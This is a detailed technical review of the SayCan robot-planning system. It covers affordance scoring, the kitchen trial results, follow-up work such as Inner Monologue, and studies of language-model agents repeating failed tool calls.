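The value functions came from reinforcement learning in a simulator, using a method described in *MT-Opt* (2021). The method trains a function $Q(s, a, \ell)$, which estimates the reward to expect if the robot makes the small movement $a$ in state $s$ while attempting the skill $\ell$. To judge the state itself, SayCan uses the best available movement:

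$$v(s, \ell) = \max_a Q(s, a, \ell).$$

The robot can move in infinitely many ways, so the program cannot try them all. It samples a batch of movements, keeps the ones with the highest estimates, samples more around those, and repeats. A second network altered the simulated images to look like photographs so that the function would also work on real camera images.

In one example from Ahn and colleagues, a Red Bull can and an apple are in front of the robot, and the values for picking up each of them are high. In another, the robot is driving through an empty part of the room, and the values for picking up anything are low.

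However, the value function estimates how well one policy would do in simulation, while a different policy controls the real robot. Reinforcement learning produced both the value function and a policy, but the cloned policies succeeded more often, so the researchers used those to move the real arm. The two kinds of policy might fail on different objects. For example, an apple that was easy to grasp in simulation could be hard for the cloned policy, and the score wouldn't reflect that.

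This makes the score for picking more believable as a judgment that the object is there and within reach than as a success rate. The researchers' open-source version of SayCan, in which a simulated arm moves blocks and bowls on a table, also supports this interpretation. It had no value function, so they used an object detector instead.

### How much of the score people set

In theory, a value function trained on rewards of 0 and 1 directly gives the probability of success. In practice, the values for picking had a minimum of about 0.2 when the skill was impossible and a maximum of about 0.5 when it worked. The researchers chose these limits by experiment and stretched the range between them:

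$$\text{score}_{\text{pick}} = \frac{v - 0.2}{0.5 - 0.2}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1.}$$

A raw value of 0.5, which in theory would mean that the robot fails half the time, becomes an affordance score of 1. Any raw value below 0.2 becomes 0, which rules out the step whatever its language score, because the two scores are multiplied. Between these limits, stretching the values also enlarges errors, so an error of 0.03 in the raw value becomes an error of 0.10 in the affordance score.

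Picking was the only skill in the main experiments that had a learned score. Simple rules supplied the rest:

| Skill | Affordance score | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | Rescaled value function | The camera image |
| Find an object, go to a place | $(100 - d)/100$, with $d$ in meters | Distance to a known location |
| Put down an object | 1.0 | Nothing |
| Done | 0.1 | Nothing |
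| Use a drawer (separate test) | Possible if the robot is next to the drawer | The robot's position |

The navigation formula gives similar scores to all destinations in a kitchen. A place ten meters away scores 0.90 and one right beside the robot scores 1.00, so distance alone can change the robot's choice only when the language model scores the options almost equally. The formula also gives its highest score to going where the robot already is, so Ahn and colleagues added a rule against repeating a completed skill, such as driving to the table where the robot is standing.

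The "find an apple" skill drives the robot to the apple's stored coordinates without searching, because the researchers assumed that the location of every object was known. If the apple were gone, finding it would still score as high as before. Nothing would indicate a problem until the robot's camera showed an empty counter and the score for picking up the apple stayed low.

SayCan always gives putting something down a feasibility score of 1.0, even when the robot's hand is empty, because the researchers found they could rely on the language model to place an object only after picking one up. One passage of the paper's appendix mentions a score based on the state of the gripper, but the value listed is 1.0 in every case. Google Research's demonstration shows the effect slightly. At the first step of a task that starts with a spilled orange soda, the robot has not yet found the soda, but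 "put down the orange soda" has an overall score of 0.02 and "pick up the orange soda" only 0.01, both far too low to be chosen.

SayCan gives "done" an affordance score of 0.1 so that the plan ends when no other skill is feasible. This can rarely happen, because putting something down is always rated possible and driving somewhere nearly always is. The low score also makes the robot less likely to stop. Suppose the user wanted two sodas, the robot has delivered one, and the language model gives "done" 0.70 and "find a pepsi" 0.20. If driving to the can has an affordance score of 0.95, the products are 0.07 for "done" and 0.19 for "find a pepsi", so the robot carries on. Ahn and colleagues show a real run in which the affordance scores kept the robot from stopping after the first of two sodas.

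A fixed score is reasonable for a skill that nearly always works, and SayCan's rule can usefully take estimates from any source. But in the main experiments, the system perceived the room only through the scores for picking up objects. The rest of its information about the kitchen came from a list of coordinates.

### Is a probability of text a chance of progress?

The assumption about successful skills is a strong one, because $p(\ell \mid i)$ is only the probability that the language model assigns to a string of words. That probability is related to whether the step is useful, since the examples in the prompt show useful steps, but it also depends on things unrelated to usefulness.

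The length of a step's label affects its score. The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so each piece can only lower it. If every piece had a probability of 0.9, a label with three pieces would score 0.73 and one with six would score 0.53, even if the steps were equally good. The penalty is smaller when the later words are easy to predict, as "chips" is after "multigrain". For this reason, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), several of whom had also worked on SayCan, consider the raw probability "a rather poor scoring function" in *Robots That Ask For Help*. They use a multiple-choice question instead. The language model writes several possible steps, the program labels them with letters, and the model then predicts a single letter, so the length of a step no longer affects its score.

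Different ways of saying the same thing also compete for a model's probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC". A model divides its probability between the two words, so if only "computer" is on the list of answers, it can score lower than a worse answer that has no synonym. Similarly, a kitchen robot's list might contain "find a coke can" when the model would be just as likely to write "find a can of coke" or "get a soda". The paper corrects for this by adjusting each option's score for how likely the option already was in that kind of task, which improved results on many multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

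According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the competition cannot change the answer if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two listed ones. In SayCan, the result also depends on the affordance scores. In the apple example, the two labels have a combined probability of 0.90, which leaves at most 0.10 for everything else the model might have written. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to other ways of saying "pick up the apple", adding it to the label's probability would raise the product for picking only from 0.05 to 0.06, and the robot would still find the apple first.

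SayCan's prompt probably reduces the problem, because its exemplars show the model the exact phrases on the list. But Ahn and colleagues found that mentioning some objects too often shifted the model's scores toward those objects. Numbering the steps and writing the exchange as a dialogue both helped. Their final prompt still has mistakes. One exemplar tells the robot to "find an dried fruit", and another has it pick up some cheese without finding it first.

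The user's own wording matters less than the wording of the labels, since the system does not score the instruction.

Multiplication creates a further difficulty, because language scores used alone only have to put the skills in the right order, but in a product the size of the gaps between them matters too. Suppose the apple is partly hidden, and the robot's score is 0.70 for picking it up and 0.95 for finding it. With language scores of 0.50 for picking and 0.40 for finding, the products are 0.35 and 0.38, so the robot looks for the apple. A more confident language model might rank the skills the same way but give scores in proportion to the squares of those numbers, 0.25 and 0.16. The products are then proportional to 0.175 and 0.152, so the robot tries to pick up the apple instead.

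So the product of the two scores is best regarded as a way of ranking skills that often works and is motivated by the derivation. The derivation would hold literally only if language scores matched how often each step helps and affordance scores matched how often each skill succeeds. The researchers had no direct measurement of how often each step helps, and they adjusted the affordance scores by hand. The wide margins in the demonstration suggest that the ranking can still work because rough scores are enough when one skill is far ahead of the others.

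### Possible, but not needed

SayCan can give a high score to a step that achieves nothing, because the affordance score measures only whether the robot can do the step, not whether it is useful now. Suppose the user asks the robot to put a coke can on the counter, and the robot is already holding one. The language model receives only the instruction, and most of its examples of moving objects begin with finding them, so it is likely to score "find a coke can" highly. The affordance score can also be high, because the robot is able to drive to where coke cans are kept.

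The rule against repeating completed skills helps only if the program registers that this one is complete. Ahn and colleagues included such cases in their tests by giving the same request with the robot in different positions and holding different things. The derivation handles these cases poorly because it assumes that a successful skill makes progress with probability $p(\ell \mid i)$. How much a step helps also depends on what the robot already has, and the language model receives no information about that.

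### When failure does damage

The assumption that a failed skill makes no progress treats failure as harmless. That is nearly true when the gripper closes on air, since the robot loses only a little time, but it is wrong when the gripper drops an open can and leaves the kitchen in a worse state than before.

Taking this into account would require a third number, the harm $h$ that a failure would do. If $u$ is the usefulness of a skill and $p$ its chance of success, the robot would then maximize

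$$p\,u - (1-p)\,h$$

instead of $p\,u$. Say that picking up an open can has a usefulness of 0.60 and a chance of success of 0.80, while finding a sponge has 0.45 and 0.95. SayCan's products are 0.48 and 0.43, so the robot reaches for the can. If a dropped can does as much harm as a fully useful step does good, so that $h = 1$, its value falls to 0.28. Failing to find a sponge harms nobody, so the sponge keeps its 0.43 and wins. (These numbers are invented too.)

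SayCan has no term for the damage a failed action might cause, and one would be hard to estimate because the reward for an attempt was only 1 or 0. A grasp that missed counted the same as one that swept three cans onto the floor. Excluding unsafe episodes from the demonstrations kept the cloned policies from learning to imitate collisions, and Google Research lists hardware safety layers and an emergency stop on the robot. These measures make individual movements safer but do not affect which skill the robot chooses.

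### Skills that are not on the list

SayCan always picks the best step on its list, even when all of them are bad. It can't pick a step that has no label on the list, because that step gets no score. *Open-vocabulary Queryable Scene Representations for Real World Planning* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of watering a plant, which SayCan fails to do because none of its labels mentions a plant. For the same reason, it can't ask the user a question or report that a task is impossible. In a test of 55 kitchen tasks, SayCan could not do 35 because it lacked information about the scene.

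NLMap creates some of the robot's skills for each instruction. The robot first explores the room and stores an image-based description and a position for everything that looks like an object. When an instruction arrives, a language model proposes which objects the task might involve, and NLMap looks for them in the stored map. For each object it finds, it adds a skill, "find the [object]", which drives the robot to that position. The prompt's examples teach the planner to answer "done" immediately if the necessary objects are missing.

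The robot can easily drive to a new object because the same navigation program works for any position, but picking the object up takes a policy trained on the right kind of object. NLMap can accept new names for things the robot already knows how to grasp, so "pick up the red can" and "pick up a tin of coke" both run the existing skill for a coke can. It cannot teach the robot to grasp new kinds of objects. Ahn and colleagues call the range and quality of the skills SayCan's main bottleneck.

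A longer list also slows every decision. SayCan's original program computes the probability of each label separately, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of skills. *LoTa-Bench* (2024) compared this with a method that has the model generate one answer while steering it toward text on the list. On one set of household tasks with a small model, scoring every label took 1,649 minutes and the steered method took 87. The steered method also completed slightly more of the subgoals, 24.8% against 21.7%.

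*LLM-Planner* (2022) found a similar drawback when it rebuilt SayCan's ranking for a simulated household. It limited the list of candidate skills to the types of object present, which a robot would not normally know in advance. Even with this shorter list, SayCan called the language model 22 times per task, compared with 7 for a planner that wrote its steps freely. A robot with a few dozen skills can score them all, but in a household with thousands of possible combinations of action and object, somebody has to decide beforehand which ones the robot will consider.

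## How well did SayCan do in a real kitchen?

With PaLM as its language model, SayCan completed 74% of its test requests in a practice kitchen and 60% in a working office kitchen. It chose the right steps 84% of the time in the practice kitchen and 81% in the office kitchen, so some tasks failed only because the robot could not carry out a correct plan. Ahn and colleagues ran this trial in 2022 with their own robots and 101 requests.

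### The trial

The robot worked with 15 objects, including soda cans, bags of chips, an apple and a sponge. It could drive to five known places: two counters, a table, the trash can and the user. It had learned its skills in a practice kitchen that copied the real one.

Three people judged whether each plan would fulfil the request, and it counted as a planning success if at least two said it would. Three people also watched the robot and judged whether it had done the task, and it counted as an execution success if at least two said it had. A request could have several correct plans. For example, a robot asked to throw away a can and bring a sponge could do either first.

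The requests came in seven families. Some requests in the crowd-sourced family came from online workers, who read a description of something that had happened, such as an apple being moved in front of them, and wrote what they would have asked the robot to do. Others came from people in the office kitchen who knew what the robot could do.

| Family (number of requests) | Example | Practice kitchen: planned (%) | Practice kitchen: completed (%) | Real kitchen: planned (%) | Real kitchen: completed (%) |
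|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15) | Let go of the coke can | 100 | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| Reworded nouns (15) | Bring me a fruit | 67 | 47 | 60 | 40 |
| Reworded verbs (15) | Restock the rice chips on the far counter | 100 | 93 | 93 | 73 |
| Explicit steps (15) | Pick up the rice chips and move them to the far counter | 93 | 87 | 93 | 47 |
| Dependent on the robot's state (11) | Put the coke can on the far counter, when the robot already holds it | 64 | 55 | 64 | 55 |
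| Crowd-sourced (15) | Red Bull is my favorite drink, can I have one? | 87 | 87 | 73 | 60 |
| Long (15) | Throw away the coke I spilled and bring something to clean with | 73 | 47 | 73 | 47 |
| All (101) | | 84 | 74 | 81 | 60 |

The real-kitchen figures for each instruction family add up to 80 correct plans (79%) and 59 completed tasks (58%), slightly below the printed totals.

Reworded nouns were harder for the robot than reworded verbs, even though most of these tasks were short. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the robot having 20 objects and places to choose from but only six verbs.

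SayCan's planning declined much less in the real kitchen than the robot arm's performance did. SayCan made five fewer correct plans than in the practice kitchen, which could easily be chance, but completed 16 fewer tasks, which is more than chance would explain. The largest drop in completed tasks was in the family with explicit steps. SayCan planned 14 of those 15 tasks correctly in each kitchen, but completed 13 in the practice kitchen and only seven in the real one.

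### How precise the figures are

A success rate from $n$ attempts is only an estimate of how often the robot would succeed in general. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The robot completed 75 of 101 tasks in the practice kitchen, which gives an interval of about 65% to 82% for its success rate. It completed seven of the 15 long tasks, and the interval there, about 25% to 70%, is too wide to show much about how reliable SayCan was on long tasks. In the state-dependent family, seven of 11 plans were correct, which gives an interval of about 35% to 85%.

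These intervals are calculated as if the requests were a random sample of what people might ask, which they were not. They also can't show how much the outcome of a single request varies between runs.

The first version of the paper, from April 2022, used FLAN and gives some idea of that because it lists the result of every request. One request, to pick up the apple and move it to the trash, appears twice in the practice kitchen. The robot planned it correctly both times but completed it only once. Of the 46 requests attempted in both kitchens, FLAN planned five correctly in only one kitchen. The robot is listed as failing the request to bring a drink and a snack after a workout, though a series of photographs in the same paper shows it completing that request.

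### Did grounding nearly double performance?

Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that grounding the language model through affordances "nearly doubles the performance over the non-grounded baselines". They compared only SayCan's plans with those of two versions without affordance scores, one that ranked skills by language score alone and one that matched freely written steps to the nearest skill. The FLAN results come from the April version of the paper.

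| Correct plans (%) | PaLM, both scores | PaLM, language score only | PaLM, free writing | FLAN, both scores | FLAN, language score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 100 | 73 | 87 | 67 | 33 |
| Reworded nouns | 67 | 53 | 53 | 60 | 53 |
| Reworded verbs | 100 | 87 | 93 | 80 | 53 |
| Explicit steps | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Dependent on the robot's state | 64 | 18 | 36 | 64 | 18 |
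| Crowd-sourced | 87 | 67 | 80 | 73 | 60 |
| Long | 73 | 67 | 60 | 47 | 20 |
| All | 84 | 67 | 74 | 70 | 38 |

The claim is wrong for PaLM, which improved by about a quarter, from 67% to 84%. The researchers wrote the sentence for FLAN, which went from 38% to 70%, and left it in the paper when they switched to PaLM.

Ichter and Hausman write in Google's blog post that grounding nearly halves errors. Planning errors fell by about half with both models, from 33% to 16% with PaLM and from 62% to 30% with FLAN.

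It holds less well against free writing, where PaLM's errors fell from 26% to 16%. The difference is ten plans out of 101, and chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 points between two samples of this size. A request-by-request comparison would be more sensitive, since both versions received the same requests.

The affordance scores mattered most in the state-dependent family of tasks. PaLM planned two of the 11 tasks correctly without the scores and seven with them. FLAN's results were the same, although PaLM was the better planner overall. With only 11 tasks, the exact match is partly luck, but similar results make sense because even a better language model has no information about where the robot is or what it is holding.

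On long tasks, by contrast, adding the affordance scores gave PaLM only one more correct plan. Its language scores apparently already favored finding a can before picking it up. FLAN, however, correctly planned only three of the 15 tasks that had explicit steps when it used language scores alone, and all 15 when it used both scores. Those requests begin with the words "pick up", so FLAN probably favored picking up an object before the robot had driven to it, and the affordance score corrected this.

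Free writing can also lose details of the request when the program matches the model's phrase to a skill. Asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the model reasonably wrote "find a drink", but the program matched this phrase to "find a coke can" without considering the request. SayCan scores each skill with the whole request in the prompt, so the workout can still influence the choice of drink.

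### What the language model contributed

The researchers also removed the language model that plans the steps. In one version, they gave the whole request directly to the network that moves the robot, as if the request were the label of a skill. This version completed none of the 101 tasks because the network could handle only the fixed set of commands it had learned.

In the other version, a program first replaced the request with the most similar known command or sequence of commands. This version completed 60% of the single-skill tasks and none of the others, which was 9% of all tasks.

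These baselines are weak. Comparing SayCan with them shows that a request has to be split into steps the robot knows, but not that a large language model has to do it. The comparison between FLAN and PaLM is more useful, because both versions had the same skills and affordance scores. Replacing FLAN with PaLM raised planning success from 70% to 84% and execution success from 61% to 74%. Four of the additional correct plans were for long tasks and five were for single skills. Ichter and Hausman take this as the first sign that progress in language models carries over to robots. The result does suggest that a better planner can help a robot without any new training in movement.

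### Why plans failed

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. This split is best treated as approximate, because both versions of the paper give the same figures even though FLAN made almost twice as many errors as PaLM in the practice kitchen.

The split between language-model and affordance errors also leaves out the tasks that failed after a correct plan. In the practice kitchen, 26 tasks failed with PaLM, 16 because of the plan and ten because of the robot's execution. If the split applies there, roughly ten of the 16 planning failures came from the language model and six from the affordance scores. In the real kitchen, 42 tasks failed, half of them after a correct plan.

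On long tasks, the language model's most common mistake was stopping early, for example after bringing the first of two objects. FLAN was inconsistent across similar requests. It planned correctly for "two different sodas" but not for "two sodas", and for throwing away two cokes but not for moving three to the trash can.

The system also had trouble with negation. When asked for something that isn't an apple, it may bring an apple, probably because the word "apple" in the request makes "find an apple" a more likely continuation and "isn't" does too little to counteract this. Descriptions that require knowledge of a product, such as a drink with caffeine or a sugary drink, were also difficult.

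FLAN's list also casts doubt on Ahn and colleagues' view that the system is robust to the user's wording. The robot threw away "the jalapeno chips" but failed when the request left out "the". It also failed to move a "ppsi" to the "close cuonter", one of two requests with deliberate typing errors. The robot tried each request only once in that kitchen, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

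Affordance errors occurred when the value function failed to recognise an object that the robot could have picked up. In one run, the robot drove to the counter twice, but the score for picking up a bag of chips stayed low both times. The same happened with a sponge in another run. The language model had chosen sensible steps, but multiplying its scores by the low affordance scores ruled them out. These errors caused most of FLAN's failures in the state-dependent family, even though affordance scores helped most with those tasks.

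### Explaining before scoring

To deal with negation, Ahn and colleagues used the chain-of-thought version of SayCan, in which PaLM writes a short explanation before the program scores the skills.

If the user wants a snack other than an apple, the explanation might end with the decision to bring an energy bar. The model then scores the skills right after reading "energy bar", so it no longer has to work out the negation while choosing a step.

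The only evidence for this version is three successful runs, and the researchers give no success rate. Its prompt also included an example with a negation. The runs therefore show that the method can work, but not how often, or whether it would help with a kind of negation that the prompt's examples don't cover.

### How much the prompt matters

In the text-only simulator, most of the gain from adding exemplars came from the first four. With four exemplars, 82% of plans were correct and ended with "done", compared with 80% with eight. The errors with four were mostly in long tasks.

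The simulator is easier than a kitchen because it generates affordance scores consistent with the known solution. With the full prompt, FLAN planned 88% of the simulated requests correctly, but 70% of the 101 requests in the practice kitchen. Affordance errors account for only part of the gap, because the two sets of requests also differ.

Some of the kitchen requests closely resemble the exemplars. One exemplar shows how to let go of a banana, and one request is to let go of a coke can. In another exemplar, the robot throws away a drink and brings a new one. The trial therefore mostly tests variations on familiar tasks, which may be what a kitchen robot needs, rather than planning in general.

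### Correct plans that the robot could not carry out

The limits of the robot's skills were clearest in tasks with drawers. The researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers and an example that used them. SayCan planned every drawer task correctly but completed only 33% of them. Adding a skill to the planner took little more than a label, a score and an example, but making the skill work reliably was much harder.

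*RT-1* (2022), a later Google project, measured how much the robot's movements affect SayCan's success. It introduced a new network for controlling the same kind of robot, trained on about 130,000 demonstrations. Its team overlapped with SayCan's, so this is not an independent check. The team had SayCan plan 15 tasks of about ten steps each, with three different networks moving the robot, all trained on the same demonstrations. A slightly different prompt raised planning success to 87%, compared with 73% for the original SayCan.

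| Network that moved the robot | Completed in the first kitchen (%) | Completed in the second kitchen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gato, a design from DeepMind, reduced in size | 33 | 0 |
| BC-Z, the design used in SayCan | 53 | 13 |
| RT-1 | 67 | 67 |

The robots had learned their skills in rooms modeled on the first kitchen. In the second, SayCan's original design completed only two of the 15 tasks, although its plans were as good as in the first. RT-1 completed ten tasks in each kitchen. Its lead of eight tasks in the second kitchen is too large to be chance, though its lead of two in the first could be.

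The practice kitchen was modeled on the real one, so SayCan's 60% completion rate in the real kitchen doesn't indicate how well the robot would have done in a different kitchen.

### Tests outside Google

No outside group seems to have repeated the 101 requests. The closest substitutes are versions of SayCan that other researchers built to compare with their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it well.

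In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) built a version of SayCan for VirtualHome, the household simulator in which most of GPT-3's plans had failed to run. They tested it on 100 tasks in seven simulated homes. Because the simulator can check whether an action is possible, they could give SayCan perfect affordance scores.

| Planner | Plans that would run (%) | Plans judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
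| Free writing, matched to the nearest action | 72.5 | 38.2 |
| SayCan with perfect affordance scores | 100 | 28.9 |
| SayCan with 6% of the affordance scores wrong | 97.3 | 22.6 |

Even with perfect information about what was possible, SayCan produced plans that would all run but were correct less than a third of the time. Free writing did better, although SayCan had outperformed it in Google's kitchen.

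VirtualHome was a much harder setting for SayCan than the kitchen, with more than 50,000 combinations of action and object, far too many to score at every step. Raman and colleagues therefore had the language model suggest a step and then scored up to 1,500 similar ones. With so many possible actions, the affordance scores rule out few bad options, and the decision depends almost entirely on the language scores. The Google team had also tuned its prompt and labels to a small set of skills. The result makes it doubtful that SayCan would plan as well with a long list of skills and no such tuning, though it doesn't contradict the 84% from the kitchen.

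The same study includes a comparison on a physical robot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot with a single arm. Spot had 14 general skills, such as walking to an object or picking it up. It was given six tasks in each of two rooms, including ironing a shirt and putting away groceries. Raman and colleagues' planner, which prompts the language model for a correction when a step turns out to be impossible, scored 76% higher than SayCan on plan correctness. The size of that lead is very uncertain because there were only 12 combinations of task and room.

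## Can the agent recover when an action fails?

Suppose a robot closes its gripper on a soda can and the can slips out. SayCan's prompt lists the skills the robot has run but not their outcomes, so the language model rates bringing the can to the user as the most likely next step. The affordance score for picking up the can stays high, but the language score for picking it up again is low, so the robot may well drive off without it.

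ReAct's agent has the result of every earlier action in its context when it chooses the next one, so it can recover from a failure, but it doesn't always do so. On HotpotQA, one of its frequent reasoning errors was to keep repeating the same thought and action.

### Reporting results to the robot's planner

In *Inner Monologue*, Huang and colleagues kept SayCan's robot, skills and affordance scores, with PaLM as the planner, and added text feedback. After each skill, a trained detector compared camera images from before and after and estimated how likely it was that the skill had succeeded. If the estimate was too low, the program wrote in the prompt that the skill had failed. The fullest version also listed the objects in view, such as a coke can and an apple.

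The robot received eight different requests, from picking up a snack to putting a coke in the top drawer. In some trials, a person interfered while the robot was moving so that the skill would fail.

| Tasks | SayCan (%) | With success reports (%) | With success reports and object lists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | 50.0 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| Driving and picking up | 50.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
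| Drawers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 100.0 |
| Picking up objects, disturbed | 12.5 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Driving and picking up, disturbed | 0.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| All | 30.8 | 48.7 | 60.4 |

SayCan completed almost none of the tasks in which the researchers interfered, because it has no explicit way to retry a step. The overall success rates therefore depend partly on how often the researchers interfered.

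The three versions shared 120 trials, so each had only about 40. The percentages are consistent with 12 successes out of 39 for SayCan and 19 out of 39 with success reports, and some entries probably come from just four trials. The rise from 30.8% to 60.4% is more than chance would explain, but there were too few trials to show how much each kind of report contributed.

The 60.4% result also relied on a person to supply the object lists. Huang and colleagues tried two object-recognition models on ten kitchen runs to see whether software could supply them instead. One missed 28% of the objects. The other missed fewer, but about 60% of the objects it reported weren't there. The version that used only success reports didn't need this help.

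In a second experiment, a robot arm at a table worked without human help. It had to finish a stack of blocks in one task and sort fruit from bottles in the other, and the researchers added random errors to its movements. The arm succeeded in 20% of runs when the planner received only a list of objects made at the start. Success rose to 45% with a list updated after every step, 40% with reports of whether each step had succeeded, and 90% with both. The planner needed updated lists to include a block that was hidden at first, and success reports to detect failed grasps and retry them. With only ten runs of each task, the exact figures are uncertain, but the combined gain is large.

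### What a false report does

If a success detector wrongly reports a failure, the robot makes an unnecessary second attempt. If it misses a real failure, the planner continues as though the robot were holding the can, as SayCan always did after a failed grasp.

The second mistake is usually worse. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt works, $f$ the chance that the detector reports success after a failure, and $g$ the chance that it reports failure after a success. Suppose the robot repeats the skill until it gets a report of success, and every attempt starts afresh. When the planner moves on, the chance that the skill has really succeeded is

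$$\frac{p(1-g)}{p(1-g) + (1-p)f}.$$

Say that the skill works 60% of the time. Without a detector, the planner is right to move on in 60% of cases. With $f$ and $g$ both at 0.1, it is right in 93%. Raising $f$ to 0.3 lowers this to 82%, while raising $g$ to 0.3 lowers it only to 91%, although the robot then needs about a quarter more attempts. (These numbers are invented.)

To avoid false reports of success, Huang and colleagues trained a second model to identify from the two images which skill the robot had just performed. The program reported success only if both models agreed.

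An accurate report helps only if the planner uses it. In some runs, the language model ignored the object list and chose skills for objects that were not there. The model could also change its plan after a failure instead of just repeating the action. In one run on the simulated table, the robot failed to lift a purple block. When given a hint that the block was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one and completed the task.

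### ReAct against an imitation of Inner Monologue

Yao and colleagues argue that Inner Monologue's text is mostly feedback and contains little thinking. To test the difference, they rewrote the thoughts in their ALFWorld examples to restate only the current situation and what the agent still had to do. They removed the overall plan and the common-sense guesses about where to find an object.

With the best of six prompt sets, agents completed 71% of the games using ReAct's thoughts and 53% using the imitation. The averages over all six sets were 57% and 48%. Agents using the imitation often misjudged whether they had finished a stage of the task and had trouble working out where an object was likely to be. But they did better at cleaning tasks, completing 68% of them with the best prompts, compared with 58% for ReAct.

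This comparison tests two styles of thought and doesn't show that ReAct would control a robot better than Inner Monologue. Both agents in the game received the same accurate observations after every action. In the kitchen, the reports mattered because the planner had no other way to learn that a grasp had failed. A valid command always works in the game, so an agent never needs to repeat one because of bad luck. The imitation of Inner Monologue also lacked the real system's affordance scores and success detector.

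### How recording a failure can encourage repetition

Yao and colleagues suspected that ReAct's loops came from greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the model's most likely next piece of text. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) investigated another possible cause, the record of the failed action.

Let $C$ be the context before an attempt, $a$ an action that will fail, and $o$ the error message it produces. Gumaan defines the corrective gain of the record as

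$$G(a) = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o),$$

where $\pi(a \mid C)$ is the probability that the model writes $a$ in context $C$. A positive gain means that recording the failure made the model less likely to write the same action again, which is the purpose of recording it.

Gumaan measured this in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that used simulated office tools such as a calendar and a contact list. Each failing call was the correct call with a small error, such as a missing argument. The gain was negative for all six models and averaged about −1.03 per token of the call, which multiplies the odds of each token by $e^{1.03}$, or 2.8.

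Gumaan compared the probabilities of four candidate calls: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it failed. The correct call also became more likely because it resembles the failed one, but its increase was much smaller.

There are two possible explanations. The models might misunderstand the error message, or they might be copying text that is now in their context. Gumaan separated these by replacing the error message with a neutral reply, $o_0$, which acknowledged the call without giving its result. The increase in repetition then splits into two parts:

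$$-G(a) = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}{\pi(a \mid C)}}_{\text{wording of the call}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C, a, o)}{\pi(a \mid C, a, o_0)}}_{\text{report of failure}}.$$

For the smallest model, the wording contributed 21.7 and the report of failure contributed 2.2. Across the models, the wording accounted for 83% of the effect. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, even when the new message named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the call a second time inside the message made repetition more likely, as did each further failure of the same call, so an agent that has already repeated itself is more likely to do so again.

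In a second test, on repairing Python programs, the real error messages made the models slightly less likely to write the same faulty program again, but having that program in the context had a far larger effect.

### Ways to break the loop

If the wording of a failed call leads the model to repeat it, the program around the model can leave that wording out. Gumaan replaced the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong, which removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from describing the error. Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls did not change how likely it was to repeat them.

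Gumaan then let one model, the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5, attempt 24 tasks by itself with greedy decoding. The table gives the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failed action, and the share of runs that used up all their steps after repeating an action.

| What the program did after a failure | Tasks completed (%) | Repeated failures (%) | Runs ending in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
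| Kept the call and the error, as in ReAct | 42 | 31 | 29 |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58 | 24 | 17 |
| Described the failure without quoting the call | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Kept the record but blocked the same call from being written | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Deleted the failed step | 33 | 80 | 67 |

Deleting the failed step led to by far the most repetition, because it restores the context that led to the failure, and under greedy decoding the same context produces the same action. Some randomness in the model's choices would weaken this effect. The context therefore has to change after a failure, preferably without including a copy of the failed call.

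Fewer repetitions did not lead to more completed tasks. In one run where repeating the same call was blocked, the model added pieces of the error message to the faulty call as an extra argument, which avoided an exact repeat but did not fix the error. The instruction not to repeat calls did raise success from 10 tasks to 14, although its effect on repetition could have been due to chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. A model this small also has other problems, such as writing ordinary prose in 18% of its actions where the program needed a tool call.

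### Do larger models repeat themselves?

Gumaan tested no frontier models. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model. A line fitted to all six results puts the effect at zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that figure ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan rightly does not rely on the estimate.

More capable models can still get stuck. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, gave four models tasks that combined up to five HotpotQA questions. They counted the tasks in which an agent repeated a tool call with the same arguments.

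| Model | Choosing one call at a time (%) | Planning all calls first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 45.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The plan-first agents wrote a new plan only when a call failed. Otani and colleagues suggest that replanning helped because the agent had to reconsider all the remaining steps, which made it less likely to simply repeat the failed call.

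Capability alone can't explain these differences, since the two models that repeated themselves most were the stronger reasoners. One possible cause is that the program discarded the agents' reasoning between tool calls. The researchers describe each choice as depending on the question and the earlier calls and results, but don't mention earlier reasoning. In one of their examples, Gemini seems to start its reasoning over after each failed search. If the program did discard the reasoning, agents that keep it, as newer Claude models do, might repeat themselves less.

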